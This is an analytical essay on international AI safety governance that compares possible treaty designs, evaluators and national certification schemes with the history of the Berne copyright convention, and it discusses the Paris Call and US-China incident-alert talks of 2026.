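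This could work well for finding large training runs, which need many specialized chips from a few manufacturers. However, Trager and colleagues note that a developer might split a run among several data centres to stay below the limit. A licence also doesn't show whether its holder has ignored a bad test result, which employees are more likely to know. In the Paris Call, a declaration that governments and AI companies signed on 9 November 2026, policymakers promised whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

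### One holdout among ten developers

When a country stayed outside the Berne Convention, foreign authors mainly lost income from that country's market. British novelists earned little in America before 1891, but they still earned royalties in London. AI can do much more damage abroad, for example if someone uses a model to design a pathogen or attack power grids. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may fail to manage AI's risks even within the country that adopts it.

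Suppose ten countries have one developer each, and every developer has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a serious accident. Complying with safety rules cuts this to 0.1 percent. If the risks are independent and *k* developers comply, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.999ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ᵏ.

| Situation | Total risk if accidents are independent | Total risk if all developers share one weakness |
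|---|---|---|
| No rules | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Nine comply | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| All ten comply | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Three of the nine move to the unregulated country | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| All activity moves there | 9.6% | 1.0% |

If the risks from each country are independent, a treaty can be useful even if some countries don't join. When nine out of ten countries join, they achieve about 90 percent of the reduction that all ten would, although the holdout then causes slightly more than half of the remaining risk. This is encouraging for a small group of countries that wants to start without the rest, as the founders of the Berne Convention did.

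The gains depend on developers staying where they are. If the rules apply only to development, a company can move to the unregulated country and keep its customers. It cannot escape them so easily if they also apply to selling the model, as the copyright rules in Article 53 of the EU's AI Act do. Moving also requires chips, electricity and staff, so the last row of the table is an extreme case.

The last column shows the result if the risks are not independent, assuming that all ten models have the same flaw and that any event serious enough to defeat a compliant developer's safeguards would also defeat a careless developer's. The total risk then equals that of the riskiest developer, so it does not fall until all ten countries join. Real risks probably lie between the two columns, because developers use similar methods but make different mistakes.

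The example also assumes that the holdout's developer is no riskier than the others were. If its risk were 5 percent instead of 1 percent, the total with nine complying would be 5.9 percent. A higher risk is plausible, since careless developers have the most reason to prefer a country without rules.

Even if the treaty would benefit everyone, each country has a reason to stay out. Suppose an accident would do a trillion dollars of damage, spread evenly over the ten countries, and the rules cost each country 2 billion dollars a year. A country that adopts them reduces the world's expected damage by 9 billion a year, but its own by only 0.9 billion. It therefore loses 1.1 billion a year by complying, whatever the others do. If all ten comply, each pays 2 billion a year and avoids 9 billion in expected damage. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in September of "a race to the bottom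 on AI safety", according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026). In the example, countries could end up without the rules even if they weren't competing for developers.

### Treaties that take decades

Members of the Berne Convention took 22 years to abolish formalities for foreign works and 62 to agree on a binding minimum copyright term. AI developers release new models every few months, so a safety treaty negotiated as slowly would regulate systems that were no longer in use.

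Numbers in a treaty would become outdated especially fast. In 2023 Trager and colleagues suggested, as an example, that countries license models trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois now start at 10²⁶, a hundred times higher. Developers also need less computing over time to get the same result. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the computing needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, though cheaper chips may explain part of this. If better methods alone cut the number of operations tenfold every four years, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3 × 10²³ after ten years, the time between Berne's first two conferences. A fixed threshold would then no longer cover it.

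Governments have sometimes moved faster. Japan and the European Community passed chip laws within about two years of the American one. In late 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the Chicago Convention, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Most were wartime allies, and Trager and colleagues, who cite this example, acknowledge that negotiations take much longer when interests diverge.

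Berne was slow partly because its members wrote the rights into the treaty's text, which they could change only unanimously. A safety treaty could instead designate a body to set technical standards, specify how it does so, and let it revise them. Trager and colleagues think governments could agree on such a structure within six months of a summit. But legislatures would have to accept future rules they had not seen, and they may be reluctant to do so when those rules would apply to their countries' largest companies.

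### Evaluators and collecting societies

Authors built an international network by private contract, so the organizations that test AI models might be able to do the same. But their incentives differ. A collecting society earns more when it finds another unlicensed bar, while an evaluator hired by a developer may lose its client to a more lenient evaluator when it finds a serious problem.

Independence matters more for AI evaluators than for collecting societies. Authors own their collecting society, and a radio station that buys a licence knows that the society represents authors. An evaluator's report is useful only if people believe that the developer did not influence it, yet the evaluator usually depends on the developer for access to the model. In the Paris Call, developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with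 existing practices, which leaves them considerable freedom to decide who tests what.

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) describes two common failures of certification: organizations display the certificate without doing what it stands for, or the programme doesn't achieve its goals. Authors notice fairly quickly when a collecting society fails, because their royalties don't arrive, but a weak safety evaluation could go unnoticed for years if no accident exposed it.

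Sharing data is also harder for AI evaluators than for music societies. The societies could not agree on a global database of songs while competing for publishers, and evaluators compete with one another through their tests. The signatories of the Paris Call agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing protocols and results. But a developer can train a model to pass a published test, a problem music societies don't have when they list a song's title. Evaluators would probably have to share their methods and results but keep some questions secret.

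Reciprocal contracts look most useful for testing in different languages. According to allAfrica, a UN scientific panel reported in November 2026 that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A London evaluator cannot easily judge answers in Kiswahili, just as a British music copyright society could not easily inspect bars in Brazil. The evaluator could hire a partner in Nairobi to test in Kiswahili, test in English on the partner's behalf, and use a standard contract like CISAC's. Developers would still need a reason to pay for the tests. Copyright law required music users to pay for songs, and evaluations would need a similar law or customers who insisted on them.

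### Certifying countries

Governments could give safety rules that legal force in several ways. The designs differ most in who checks the developers and what a country loses by staying out.

| Design | Who checks developers | What a holdout loses | Nearest copyright precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | National regulators, audited by an international body | Sales abroad and access to chips | American recognition of foreign chip laws |
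| Licensed private regulators | Private companies that governments license | Sales in countries that require a licence | Collecting societies |
| Framework convention | Nobody at first | Little, until a later protocol adds penalties | Berne in 1886 |
| International agency | The agency's own inspectors | Whatever other governments agree to impose | None |

Trager and colleagues favour the first design. An International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country had adopted the common standards and could enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

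A common certifier would need ten assessments to cover ten countries, whereas the countries would need 90 if each assessed the other nine. The American chip law of 1984 used a similar form of recognition, but only the United States decided which countries qualified.

The proposal's most original feature is a rule that a country could lose its certificate if it did not impose the trade bans. Governments often avoid punishing one another because each would rather someone else bore the cost. The rule would make enforcement the default. This addresses a weakness of TRIPS, which relies on a government that has suffered a loss to start a dispute. The penalty would also not depend on the size of that loss. In the example of ten countries, a holdout would comply once staying out cost it more than $1.1 billion a year.

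Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US aviation regulator checks whether other countries meet ICAO standards and can ban their airlines if they don't. China accepts foreign flight crew licences that meet ICAO's minimum standards. These arrangements combine mutual recognition with a common minimum, so a country doesn't have to accept whatever another country considers safe.

Trager and colleagues cite aviation accidents as evidence that such systems work. Accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, but much of this improvement must be due to better aircraft. They also report that 76 percent of countries complied with the international recommendations against money laundering in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but they concede that nobody can easily measure how much money laundering this prevented.

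Banning the products would be difficult. A customs officer can stop an aircraft or a crate of chips, but customers can use an AI model over the internet, and a factory may have used one to design almost anything it makes. The ban would also hurt the countries that imposed it. If the United States were uncertified, a country whose hospitals and banks ran on American models might give up its own certificate to keep using them. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could unravel the stricter version of the agreement.

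Trade law is probably a smaller obstacle. Trager and colleagues argue that existing exceptions for safety and national security would allow the restrictions, as long as governments did not use them as disguised protection for their own companies.

### Licensing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments set the results they want and license private companies as regulators to achieve them. AI developers and other regulated companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete. Governments would audit the regulators and could withdraw their licences. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the developers that such regulators would oversee.

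Private regulators could operate in many countries, obtaining a licence in each. Governments could align their licence conditions when they wanted to, and pay more when they wanted something unusual. They could also recognize tests a private regulator had carried out in another country. This would let a small country use a regulator with worldwide experience without signing a treaty.

The licence is meant to solve the evaluators' incentive problem. Suppose a private regulator has ten clients that each pay 2 million dollars a year. By passing a dangerous model, it keeps one client, worth 2 million. If the government finds out and withdraws the licence, the regulator loses all ten, worth 20 million. Looking only one year ahead, the regulator has a financial reason to be honest if the chance of being caught is above 10 percent.

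An accident that happens once in a hundred years would not expose a lax regulator often enough, so the government would have to repeat some of the regulator's tests. The government also could not judge regulators by their results for this kind of risk. To be 95 percent confident that the yearly accident risk per developer is below 1 percent, it would need about 300 developer-years without an accident (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05), or 30 years with ten developers. Hadfield and Clark's own examples include fraudulent bank transactions and illegal online content, which happen often enough to count. They don't expect regulatory markets to work in all circumstances, and these markets may fail for rare catastrophes.

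### Starting with a framework or an agency

In a framework convention, countries agree on general aims, regular meetings and a small secretariat, and add binding protocols later. Berne began in much the same way, but it included some binding duties from the start.

The ozone agreements show how quickly a framework convention can lead to specific duties. Governments signed a convention with few such duties in Vienna in 1985, and in 1987 they added the Montreal Protocol, which set dates for cutting the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Protocol restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. It also let a two-thirds majority speed up the cuts for all members, while changes to the Berne Convention needed unanimity. Agreement was easier because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were being developed. The 1992 climate convention had the same general form,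 but emissions kept rising for decades. The success of a framework for AI would therefore depend heavily on what its first protocol contained.

An international agency with its own inspectors would need much more agreement at the start. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and can refer violations to the UN Security Council. Trager and colleagues see several problems with copying it. The IAEA verifies compliance with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty only in states without nuclear weapons, while AI inspections are most needed in the most advanced countries. Referral is slow and political, and the United States and China can both veto the Council's decisions. Inspectors could also learn valuable technical secrets and pass them on.

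For these reasons, Trager and colleagues would leave inspections to national regulators. But other countries may not trust a government to inspect its own leading company. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, gave the example of an elevator: a notice that the building's owner had inspected it would be less credible than one from an outside inspector. Governments could have national regulators examine the models and an international body audit the regulators, or they could let small countries hire the international body to inspect for them.

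Copyright offers little guidance on monitoring AI safety rules. The Berne Convention's Bureau never inspected anyone, and a book's contents were public once it was on sale. Ho and colleagues expect monitoring between rival powers to be very difficult, although they think the powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

### Who signed what in November 2026

The Paris Call is the closest thing to the start of a framework. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted six countries and ten AI companies at the signing, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch government's list added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Two weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks, but the United States, China, Google and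 Meta did not sign.

Berne took several decades to grow that much, but its members had to change their laws or at least obey a treaty. The Paris Call sets no shared limits on risk. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models, and on serious incidents they recognized the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Developers promised to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The word "recognized" would let one country accept another's standards but doesn't require it to.

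Having companies sign was a sensible way to reach American developers without their government. A pledge from OpenAI covers its work in California even though the US government stayed out. But it doesn't bind a rival that refused to sign, and no foreign government can enforce it in the United States. France itself had stayed out of an earlier declaration, made on 21 September, in which leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

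Macron also argued that agreeing to the Paris principles should be a condition of market access. That would give the Call a penalty similar to the one Trager and colleagues propose. France could not impose this condition alone, because the EU controls its members' trade policy. The principles would also first have to become specific enough for an official to check. Mottley suggested that a buyer of AI services should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, a simpler condition that a small country could put in a contract. A small country may not get such a clause alone, but it might if it buys together with others.

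Guterres wanted something broader. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The UN includes the United States, China and the countries that have had the least say. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at its first AI dialogue, in July, had never taken part in a discussion on AI. But this was only an appeal, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, before any negotiations could get far.

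The number of countries that join matters less than how many developers they have. Suppose eight of the ten developers in the earlier example were American or Chinese, the risks were independent, and no developer moved to another country. An agreement between the United States and China alone would cut the total risk from 9.6 to 2.8 percent. An agreement among all the other countries would cut it only to 7.9 percent.

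Before their presidents met in Shenzhen in November, the United States and China had agreed mainly to talk and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on an alert system for such incidents at the White House in September, but Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

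A warning channel is easier to agree on than a safety rule because each side can benefit from the other's warnings without slowing its own developers. Unlike safety rules alone, it also gives each government something to withhold if the other stops reporting. Both governments still need to agree on what counts as serious. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.
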